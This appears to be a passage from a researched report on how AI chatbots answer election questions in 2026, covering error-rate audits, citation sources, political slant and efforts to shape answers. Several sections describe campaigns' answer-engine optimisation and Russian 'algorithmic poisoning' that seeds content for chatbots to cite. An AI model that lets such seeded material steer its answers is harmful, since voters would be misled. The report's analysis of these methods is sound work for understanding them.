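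The Post tested addresses in every county, so a county with a few hundred residents counted as much as Los Angeles County. The effect on the error rate is hard to predict. Rural counties usually lie within a single congressional district, which makes the district easier to find, but they have less news coverage and fewer reliable pages about local races.

For Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations*, researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI summaries, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. Robinson writes in *A Scottish Post* that they asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies on 27 March. Thirty-four percent of the answers contained misinformation. The errors listed by Local Government Lawyer include the wrong election date, wrong information on whether voters needed ID, and an invented candidate, expenses scandal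 and nepotism scandal.

The blog post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports an unusual ranking of the chatbots, with errors in 46 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 9 percent of Grok's. On average, 44 percent of answers were "at least partially wrong", which is probably a broader count than the 34 percent figure. The post also reports that BBC Wales got similar results when it tested six chatbots with fictional voter profiles days before the Welsh election.

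Local candidate lists are harder for chatbots to get right than voting procedures. A registration deadline is normally one fact for a whole state, and many websites repeat it. A list of candidates is right only if it includes everyone who is standing and nobody who has withdrawn. The chatbot also has to find the right district for every office, and many local races have little reliable information online. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher, told the Post that the date of an election and the names on the ballot don't change very quickly, so the pace of change alone is a poor excuse for errors. The companies' announced partnerships also help less with candidate lists. The data that OpenAI and Anthropic take from Democracy Works mainly cover voting procedures, and Anchor Change, whose author sits on Democracy Works' board, calls candidate information "more difficult".

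ISD's ordinary questions covered the time, place and manner of voting, so its figures don't measure how accurately chatbots list candidates. Gardner's study asked about candidates, but in 63 of the most closely watched races in the country, where chatbots have plenty of information to draw on. Both studies probably understate how often a chatbot makes mistakes about a full ballot.

### Why the rates run from 0 to 90 percent

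| Audit | What it tested | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | ChatGPT and Google, 402 answers, early 2026 | A factual claim that official sites contradict | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, 900 ordinary questions in English, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | The same answers | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
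| Gardner | Seven services, voting logistics, October 2026 | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots, guides that named a district, October 2026 | Wrong congressional district | 22% |
| Demos | Five services, three Scottish constituencies, March 2026 | Misinformation in the answer | 34% |
| Forum AI | Four chatbots, questions about elections, spring 2026 | A factual error | 36% |
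| Forum AI | The same answers | A factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

Differences in how failure is defined explain most of the range. The 90 percent figure comes from *Introducing NewsBench* by Forum AI, a company that tests AI models. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other news topics. Experts from both parties defined a good answer, and the company then adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time.

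Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 54 percent therefore failed without a factual error that the judges caught, for example because they leaned to one side or cited a foreign state-controlled news outlet. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's own experts, misread the result in a headline calling the tools "wrong 90% of the time".

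Forum AI's 36 percent covers topics such as Iran, the economy and AI as well as election procedures, so it is not a rate for voting instructions. In one error, Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. That mistake counts as much as a wrong registration deadline would. The judges also disagreed with the experts about one time in seven, so the true figure could be well above or below 36 percent.

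Accuracy also varies by chatbot. States United tested only ChatGPT and Google, which did best in ISD's audit. ChatGPT also had the lowest error rate in Forum AI's test, with errors in 9 percent of its answers on all topics, against 25 percent for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok. On elections, The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) gives Grok's rate as nearly 52 percent. In the Scottish test, however, ChatGPT did far worse than Grok. It's unclear why, but the test ran on one day with only 75 questions per service, and the companies may have prepared less for Scotland than for the US midterms.

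Whether a chatbot searched the web may matter more than which chatbot it was. ISD switched web search on for every model, but the models didn't always use it. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. A missing citation is an imperfect sign that the model didn't search, and the questions on which models skipped the search may have differed in other ways. Suzgun and colleagues came to a similar view for questions about the news, where failures to find the right page caused more than 70 percent of the errors.

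Suzgun and colleagues also found that the best chatbots answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy dropped by 11 to 13 percent when they had to write their own answers. Voters don't give chatbots a set of options, so multiple-choice scores overstate how accurately chatbots answer voters' questions.

Finally, ISD asked each question once, although a chatbot's answers vary between runs. Repeating each question would show whether a model with a 12 percent error rate always fails on the same 12 percent of questions or occasionally fails on nearly all of them. In the second case, a voter could catch many errors by asking twice.

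### What the companies say

The companies mainly object that many audits use developer interfaces (application programming interfaces, or APIs), which may lack the consumer apps' safeguards. Anthropic made this point about the Dewey Square study, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story. Innovating for the Public Good replied that its internal tests had found Claude's API and web answers comparable. OpenAI raised the same objection to Full Fact's tests, saying they did not reflect the typical ChatGPT experience.

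The objection is reasonable, but some evidence suggests that it doesn't account for the errors. ISD could not reach Muse Spark through an API, so analysts typed every question into Meta's own chatbot, and Muse Spark had the lowest score of the six. This doesn't settle the matter, because Muse Spark may be a weaker model. Settling it would require putting the same questions to the same model through both an API and its chatbot.

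A second defence is that the audits are out of date. ISD collected its answers in June, before OpenAI added Democracy Works' data to ChatGPT, and it accepts that its results may not fully reflect such improvements. The Post, however, found errors despite both companies' partnerships.

In the statements the Post printed, no company disputed its figures. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so people can judge them. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data. Anthropic said it had tested its models under pressure and strengthened its safeguards. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and stopped Alexa from making voter guides for now.

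### Errors that could cost someone a vote

Most errors would not cause anyone to lose their vote. The errors that matter are mainly those that make the rules sound looser than they are, because they can lead a voter to miss a required step. Errors that make the rules sound stricter usually cause only some extra effort.

The clearest example of chatbots making a rule sound too loose comes from Arizona. If officials there can't match the signature on a postal ballot in 2026, the voter has five calendar days after the election to confirm it. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. Election day is 3 November, so the current deadline is Sunday 8 November, while the old rule would have allowed until Tuesday 10 November. A voter who called on Monday would be too late.

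Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Muse Spark twice wrongly gave election day as 4 November. Models often gave the wrong polling place to Ohio voters who had moved and missed the deadline to update their address. Several answers suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the models gave answers stricter than the law. All six said, in at least one of the two languages, that officials could reject a postal ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope or left it undated. A court ruled in 2025 that they can't. A voter who believes the chatbot will date the envelope carefully and lose nothing, but one who has already posted an undated ballot may wrongly think it is void. Stricter answers can also do harm when the extra requirement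 is hard to meet. In Minnesota, models often said that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but any adult US citizen has been able to do it since 2024. Someone new to the state might struggle to find such a witness and give up on voting.

Omissions can do as much harm as errors. Some answers didn't mention that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have confirmed that the person may vote. A voter who doesn't know this may go home without voting. ISD's definition of an incomplete answer covers cases like these, where a voter who follows the advice could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. But in its summary, ISD counts only the 12 percent of answers that were outdated or inaccurate as able to mislead voters in a way that matters. Including incomplete answers, as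 its definition suggests, could raise the share to as much as 29 percent. Gardner's estimate of 5.9 percent is the lowest, and it includes only answers that could mislead a voter.

Pew's October figures imply that about 8 million American adults (40 percent of some 20 million) asked a chatbot about voting logistics. If each had asked one question, and 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead, a rough estimate is that nearly half a million people would have received such an answer. Far fewer would have lost a vote, because many already knew the rule, checked it elsewhere or had time to correct the mistake. None of the audits followed real voters, so they don't show how many lost a vote.

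### How accurate are the alternatives?

None of these audits put the same questions to election offices, newspapers, search engines or friends, so they don't show whether an error rate of one in eight is higher than theirs. A temporary worker at a county office may also give callers the old Arizona deadline, and a relative who last moved ten years ago is not a reliable source on registration.

The auditors used official websites as the answer key, so the audits count those sites as correct by definition. That is a sensible choice, since the office that sets a deadline usually publishes it too, but official sites also have problems. States United notes that state sites vary in quality, and ISD urges officials to look for stale pages, outdated PDFs and old election material that is still online. A voter who relies on such a page would make the same mistake as a chatbot that cites it.

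Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned audit by Stanford University researchers that will compare VoteMate, a voter guide tool, with leading LLMs on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election question each will answer. The audit should show whether a purpose-built tool makes fewer mistakes than a general chatbot, but it won't show how either compares with calling the county clerk.

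## Where do chatbots' election answers come from, and who can influence them?

Many of the errors in the ISD audit came from specific pages that someone could have corrected, as de la Fuente and colleagues point out in their advice to AI companies. When a chatbot searches the web, a search service returns results, and the LLM then opens some of them and cites a few. Anyone who wants to influence the answer has to get a page into the search results and then get the LLM to use it. That is easiest on subjects that few other pages cover.

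### Which pages chatbots cite

Chatbots mostly cite official pages when answering ordinary questions about how to vote. The six models in ISD's audit cited 9,757 sources for these questions, of which 60 percent were government pages and 25 percent came from civic non-profits. De la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sites and no sign in the mix of sources that anyone had successfully manipulated it.

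GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but their sources differed widely. GPT-5.5 cited few sources, and 95 percent of them were government pages. Gemini cited three times as many, and 38 percent were government pages. So a voter can't judge an answer's accuracy by the number of links below it, or even by the share that are official.

When ISD asked about election rumours, the models relied more on news coverage, which made up 40 percent of citations. Some also favoured their owners' platforms. A fifth of Muse Spark's citations on rumours were to social media, nearly all to Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns along with Muse Spark. Most of Gemini's social media links were to YouTube, which Google owns along with Gemini. The three models whose developers run no large social network cited social media once in total.

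Grok is the exception, since it never linked to X, its owner's network. But NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported in the spring of 2026 that some political operatives who work on chatbot answers think Grok relies on X more than other LLMs do. ISD did not test Grok's consumer app, which could behave differently.

Chatbots' answers also depend on which sources they can access. Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits and supports candidates, studied chatbot answers while building a tool for campaigns. Its co-founder Amanda Litman told NOTUS that popular chatbots often left out publications with paywalls and news companies that had sued AI firms. She said the chatbots cited Reddit and LinkedIn far more than Facebook or Instagram, and that Ballotpedia was "a huge source of information". Litman gave no figures. If she is right, a voter who asks about a governor's race may get a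 summary of a Reddit thread that leaves out the best reporting because it is behind a paywall.

### Races with few pages

A county school board race may have no newspaper coverage, no televised debate and no candidate websites. A chatbot's web search will still return results, perhaps a page about the previous election or a site that generates a guide for every county in the state. Chatbots may also fill the gap with national material. Finn, Bell and colleagues tested chatbots on election questions and found that the answers tended to skew toward the national level.

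Data voids can occur even in statewide races. Litman said that for a while, chatbots asked about the US Senate race in Mississippi did not list the Democrat. She attributed this to a lack of well-structured information about the candidate, not to deliberate censorship.

The Washington Post traced the Burke County error to myvotega.com, a partly AI-generated site. ChatGPT took the wrong district from the site and cited it. Official lookup tools usually show a district only after the voter fills in a form, so a search for the county's name is more likely to find a page like this one. Once a chatbot has the wrong district, it can still find accurate names for the candidates there from good sources. The voter then sees one false fact among several true ones, all stated in the same tone. Opening the cited page, as OpenAI advises, doesn't reveal the error because the page gives the same wrong district.

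Nobody involved was trying to mislead voters. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, told Schaul and Duncan that he was surprised ChatGPT had cited "a small beta site".

A much more prominent site, theballotbrief.com, was among the top sources that chatbots used in the Post's test. AI tools produce most of its content. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive of the video platform Rumble, said that the site draws on official government sources and gives a fuller list of candidates to users who enter an address. A site made this way can be accurate, but when one LLM writes a page and another cites it, the citation isn't independent confirmation. If the first model invents a candidate, the second can repeat the name and cite the page as its source.

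Amazon told the Post that Alexa is designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia and to avoid AI-generated databases. The Post traced only some of the errors to voter-guide sites, so cleaning up or blocking these sites would not have prevented every error.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning sources

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how LLMs choose among search results. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterms, including which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Nine came in equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, according to AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets. The tenth advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory.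 The models could open any of the articles before answering.

Hagar scored the first three citations in each answer from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). When the models had no information about the user, the citations of all six leaned left. Scores ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose first three citations included, on average, about one more left-leaning source than right-leaning sources.

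The experiment can't show why. AllSides rates publishers, and the left-leaning outlets may have had the more useful article on some of the five questions. Commercial chatbots, however, may start from less balanced search results than the experiment used. Hagar took most of the articles from answers that commercial systems had given to the same questions in September. For three of the five questions, those answers cited fewer than the three right-leaning articles needed.

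The experiment mainly tested whether stored memories about a user change the sources. Hagar gave the models one short memory at a time and compared their answers with those they gave without a memory.

| Memory about the user | Effect on the sources cited |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | That publisher appeared in the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| Is a Republican | First three citations moved right by 0.125 |
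| Is a Democrat | First three citations moved left by 0.035, which could be chance |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | First three citations moved right by 0.123, and answers cited the false article 6.3 percentage points more often |
| Is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No significant effect |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

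The shift for Republicans amounts to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. Naming a publisher has a much larger effect. A reader who once told GPT-6 Astra that they liked a particular right-leaning outlet would see it among the first three citations 78 percent of the time, up from 24 percent.

The false articles are more worrying. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 24 percent of answers with no memory and in 54 percent when the memory described a user who distrusted the media. The OpenAI models never cited them. An answer may link to a false article to dispute it, so these figures measure how often voters would come across the articles, not how often Claude endorsed them. Still, a voter who already suspects fraud would be more likely to get a link to a page that encourages that suspicion.

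Hagar used a simple research setup that gave no instructions about how to use the memories. Commercial chatbots have their own instructions, which may weaken or strengthen these effects.

### What campaigns do to shape answers

Campaigns have long tried to move their pages up Google's rankings. Consultants now sell a similar service for chatbots, which they call generative engine optimisation or answer-engine optimisation. It consists of publishing material in forms that chatbots are more likely to find and use.

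Six months before the midterms, few campaigns were trying to influence chatbots' answers. NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists from both parties, and many admitted they had spent little time thinking about LLMs. "Nobody has written that playbook yet," said Pat Dennis, president of American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates' weaknesses. His group, one of the few to say publicly that it was trying to influence chatbots, had begun publishing its research in an easily searchable form.

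Most of the other techniques are ordinary web publishing. Operatives told NOTUS that a candidate's site should state the candidate's background and positions directly, and that the same content should appear on many platforms. They consider Wikipedia important but hard for campaigns to edit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that campaigns were also publishing more material in formats they believe chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026), by Higher Ground Labs, which invests in Democratic campaign technology, advises campaigns to add accurate and substantial material to Ballotpedia, local news, official candidate statements and government pages.

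Campaigns and political groups mainly pay for monitoring and advice. Two senior analysts from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built Caucus AI, which records Gemini's, Grok's and ChatGPT's answers about candidates in each state and the sources they use. Run for Something's tool, CampSight, runs conversations with chatbots in real browser sessions. It can pose as different voters, such as a single mother concerned about child care or a retiree concerned about Social Security. It then advises the candidate on what to change. Run for Something advertises the tool as "a playbook to change" what voters hear from chatbots.

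Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for the Missouri House, told NOTUS that CampSight was very affordable. CampSight recommended keywords for his policy pages and code to make his site easier for chatbots to pick up. When it launched, more than 60 campaigns and organisations were on its waiting list, in addition to the nearly 400 candidates that Run for Something planned to endorse. NOTUS looked for an equivalent on the right and found none, although a spokesperson for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee said any campaign that ignored LLMs risked falling behind.

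There is little evidence that attempts to influence chatbots' election answers work. The most detailed comes from a study that the AI-marketing company Evertune carried out for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that the study estimated 650,000 political prompts a week, most of them to ChatGPT and Google's AI. In Georgia's Senate race, chatbots cited the issue pages of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, more than those of his Republican opponent, Mike Collins. The study attributed this to Ossoff's pages being detailed and clearly labelled. But Ossoff is also the sitting senator, and comparing two candidates can't show whether the quality of his pages or his prominence led to the citations. The citations also don't show that the answers favoured him.

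The same study found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic argument than of the Democrats'. According to the study, this is because models reproduce a message more faithfully when campaign material, official records and news coverage all express it in the same way. If so, a party would have to agree on a message and repeat it for months to improve chatbots' answers about it, and adding the message to a website in October would be too late.

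Run for Something's case study of Tom Steyer is weaker. Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor, and chatbots placed him sixth when asked to rank the candidates on affordability for working people, cost of living and education funding. NOTUS reports the view that these answers contributed to his defeat. But he finished third, higher than the chatbots ranked him. The answers also often cited Reddit threads, so they may have reflected opinions that many Californians already held. The case does suggest that heavy spending doesn't guarantee favorable answers.

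Lloyd's main evidence was that his social media reach had grown, which is weak evidence of an effect on chatbots. CampSight also found that he appeared in some answers more often than his opponents, but NOTUS gives no figures from before he used CampSight. A fair test would be to rewrite the pages of a randomly chosen half of a group of similar candidates, and compare chatbots' answers about both halves before and after.

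There is better evidence that a page can change a chatbot's answer when few other pages cover the same subject. The Burke County page changed an answer by accident, and chatbots corrected some of their errors after Full Fact published its fact-checks. Campaigns for small offices could therefore gain more from these methods than Senate candidates, about whom thousands of pages already exist.

Voters have a harder time telling who produced campaign material when it reaches them through a chatbot. A leaflet names the group that paid for it, but if a chatbot uses American Bridge's research in a paragraph about a Republican, the only sign of its origin may be a link that most people won't open.

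### Do chatbots favour well-known candidates?

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current chatbots probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. When NOTUS asked chatbots about possible 2028 presidential candidates, the answers gave more weight to the people most prominent in the news.

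A candidate does not always benefit from getting more attention in a chatbot's answers. When NOTUS asked Claude which candidate cared most about affordability, the longest part of the answer was about California Governor Gavin Newsom and dwelt on his state's homelessness and high cost of living. When asked about scandals, Claude described scrutiny of Newsom dating back to 2007.

Well-known candidates also do better in ordinary search, because newspapers write about them and other sites link to them. Velez said it is important to ask what voters would otherwise do, since few would spend hours at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but he thought chatbots were becoming more accurate.

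Chatbots may help unknown candidates in one way. Higher Ground Labs says that chatbots rank sources differently from Google, and that long, substantive pages do well with them even when few people would read those pages to the end. A candidate with no money can write such a page in a weekend. Higher Ground Labs invests in companies that help campaigns with this, so it has a financial reason to be optimistic.

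In another respect, chatbots are worse than search engines for little-known candidates. A candidate who comes eighth in a list of links is still on the page, but if a chatbot leaves the candidate out of its answer, as happened in Mississippi, the voter gets no hint that the person is running. Neither Velez nor the campaign groups compared the same candidates' exposure in chatbots and in search, so their evidence doesn't support putting a number on the difference. Still, omission looks like a bigger problem for unknown candidates than unfavourable treatment.

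### Foreign propaganda

Governments can use the same methods as campaigns. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told CyberScoop that influence operations now structure their material to rank higher in chatbots' answers. Her organisation calls this risk "algorithmic poisoning", according to Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026).

The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, across about 150 sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's narratives a third of the time.

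Researchers disagree about how much Russia deliberately plants material for chatbots to cite, and whether doing so works. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an article on whether Russia was really "grooming" chatbots or commentators were in a moral panic. A chatbot may cite a Kremlin site because somebody planted the page for that purpose, or because few other pages matched the question.

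ISD researchers put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five European languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, some of which the European Union has banned, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Questions about peace talks were more likely than others to produce these references. Pablo Maristany de las Casas argued that removing the outlets is only part of the solution, and that chatbots should also explain the outlets' conflicts of interest and why the EU has sanctioned them, ISD reported.

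A chatbot can cite a propaganda source without repeating its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* examined the answers themselves. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected that premise.

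On average, chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Some of the remaining answers were muddled. For example, Meta AI treated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a report by the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

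NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures, in which nothing challenged the false story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though a results page passed if just one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

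Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates, so the Kremlin links ISD found may largely come from the search results chatbots start with. Such links can still do harm. In NPR's test, they appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links. A more important limit is that NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 narratives. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Both conditions hold in the first hours of a new rumour.

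On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in the Texas Senate race, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, of sexual abuse. The network analysis company Graphika linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day. The next morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI summaries repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. Google's summary cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

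Jessica Brandt argues in her article that chatbots made the story seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer. She adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots, and that search engines returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little coverage in the previous decade. Nobody knows how many Texans asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, but the number was probably far smaller than the video's audience.

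Operators can also place propaganda in legitimate news outlets. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Telling a chatbot to prefer real news organisations would not filter out such stories.

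### Domestic conspiracy theories and official pages

Americans hear many more election conspiracy theories from each other than from foreign governments, and chatbots consistently reject the familiar ones. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 for its report *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* The researchers posed as people who sympathised with claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and pressed the chatbots when they disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the report, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that this surprised him because he had expected the chatbots to end up agreeing with the user.

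This is a harder test than ISD's single questions, and it supports the same conclusion. Norden expects new rumours about ballots to resemble old ones, which would help chatbots reject them. That reasoning doesn't apply to accusations against a particular candidate, such as the one against Talarico.

The supporting detail was much less reliable. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Norden worried that such mistakes could undermine the chatbots' pushback, since a sceptical voter who finds a dead link may doubt a true answer. The chatbots were also poor at recognising AI-generated images, including ones they had made. They sometimes described these images as real photographs and invented stories about them.

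Many of the broken links led to pages from the Justice Department or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that the Trump administration had taken down. A government can therefore influence answers by deleting pages as well as by publishing them. It can also influence them by controlling the wider media. According to NPR, a study in Nature found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom.

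Chatbots favor government pages, which protects American voters from amateur guides and foreign propaganda as long as those pages are accurate. States run elections, so a false page on a federal site would often conflict with state pages. Norden said he did not know whether chatbots would keep drawing on agencies that had once been trustworthy.

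## Do chatbots treat parties and candidates evenly?

A chatbot can rely on accurate official pages and still favour one side in how it describes the parties. When The Washington Post asked six companies' models about hot-button issues, OpenAI's gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80 percent of the time, according to Digital Trends. Princeton researchers collected answers from ChatGPT users' own accounts just before the midterms for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Post examined answers about policy and the Princeton team looked for voting recommendations.

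Political slant is a systematic difference in how a chatbot treats parties, candidates or positions. Researchers and journalists use the word "bias" for at least four forms of it, and a chatbot can show one form and not another.

| Form of slant | How researchers measure it | Main weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions under forced choice | Make the model fill in a political questionnaire and compare its answers with those of parties | Voters seldom ask questions this way |
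| Tone and selection of facts | Score ordinary answers for slant, or count how often each party appears | Someone must decide what a balanced answer looks like |
| Willingness to answer | Ask the same question about each side, or as different users, and count refusals | Shows nothing about the quality of the answers |
| Change with the user's identity | Ask the same question as a Democrat and as a Republican | Doesn't show which version is fairer |

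### Opinions on questionnaires and in referenda

Most research on chatbots' political slant uses questionnaires that make the model choose from a few fixed answers to each question. Models usually come out left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, reviews this work and suggests that the lean comes from the later stages of training, when people rate the model's answers. Before those stages, models are close to the centre.

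Barmettler then tested whether the questionnaire result holds when a model votes on a real law. First, 66 LLMs answered questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. They could reply yes, rather yes, rather no or no, and Barmettler compared their replies with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. Second, nine leading models voted yes or no on 48 federal referenda from 2021 to 2026, using the government's official booklets. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the comparison because it refused so often.

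The questionnaire score counts the four replies as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Agreement on a question is 100 × (1 − d²/100²), where d is the gap between the model's reply and the party's. A model that replies "rather yes" when a party replies "yes" loses about 6 points, and one that replies "rather no" when the party replies "rather yes" loses 25. A referendum allows only two answers, so a model that disagrees with the party loses all 100 points.

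A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted in the referenda. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In the referenda, most models were closest to Die Mitte and the FDP, two parties of the centre and centre-right. The models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte in the referenda.

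The change of scale explains part of this, since mild disagreements now count in full and agreement fell with every party. But agreement fell by 37 points with the Social Democrats and only 6 with the FDP. The kind of question probably matters more. Questionnaire items are about whether an idea is good, while a referendum concerns a specific law, and voting no keeps things as they are. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referenda and Mistral in 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model that tends to vote against change will oppose many left-wing proposals even if it agrees with their aims on a questionnaire.

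Caution doesn't explain the other models' results, because they voted yes about half the time. Some of them may have learned the outcomes in training. GPT-5.4 matched the majority in 47 of the 48 referenda, including 12 of the 13 closest, and most of the referenda probably took place before its training ended. A model that repeats past results would look centrist, because centre parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referenda.

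Some models also answer differently depending on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across Switzerland's four national languages 98 percent of the time, but Mistral only 50 percent. A Swiss voter who asks Mistral in French may therefore get a different opinion from one who asks in German.

Neither test resembles how voters use chatbots, since few people tell a chatbot to answer yes or no without explanation. A left-leaning questionnaire score is a good reason to check ordinary answers for slant, but it doesn't measure how slanted those answers are.

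### Tone and selection of facts

The simplest way to look for slant in ordinary answers is to count which parties they mention. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) did this before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Their bots asked Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for". They collected about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers, so the chatbot results are much less certain.

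In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right far more often than an equal split between political families would produce. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it got more mentions than all the other families combined. In the United States, the two parties appeared about equally often. In response to questions about the most important issues, however, 83 percent of the issues in Google's results matter more to Republican voters. ChatGPT mentioned issues that matter mostly to Republicans almost twice as often as those that matter mostly to Democrats.

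These findings are based on counts of mentions, so an answer that warns voters about a far-right party counts the same as one that praises it. They therefore don't necessarily contradict the left-wing lean that chatbots show on questionnaires.

Damião and colleagues also had to decide how often each party *should* appear. For example, a party might have won 8 percent of the vote at the last election, have 15 percent in the polls and get 25 percent of news coverage. A chatbot that gives it 20 percent of mentions overrepresents it relative to votes and polls but underrepresents it relative to news coverage. The researchers compared Google and ChatGPT with all three standards. In Europe, search results mentioned the far right more than past elections, polls or news coverage would predict. Chatbots were more balanced, though there was some evidence that they overrepresented the far right and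 the Greens.

An answer can also be slanted in how it words a party's position. Polistemics tests whether LLMs relay German and Dutch parties' positions faithfully, impartially and with suitable caution, a standard Peters and colleagues call epistemic modesty. To check impartiality, a panel of three LLMs judges whether an answer praises or criticises the position, adds charged language, softens the party's own language, or presents the party's views as facts.

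The models scored 98 percent for impartiality on the German parties. Their most persistent failure was softening the parties' positions, which GPT-5.4 did more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the Chinese model Qwen3.6 Flash. This probably affects parties with harsh rhetoric the most, so a voter who compares a moderate party with a radical one may think the two are closer than they are.

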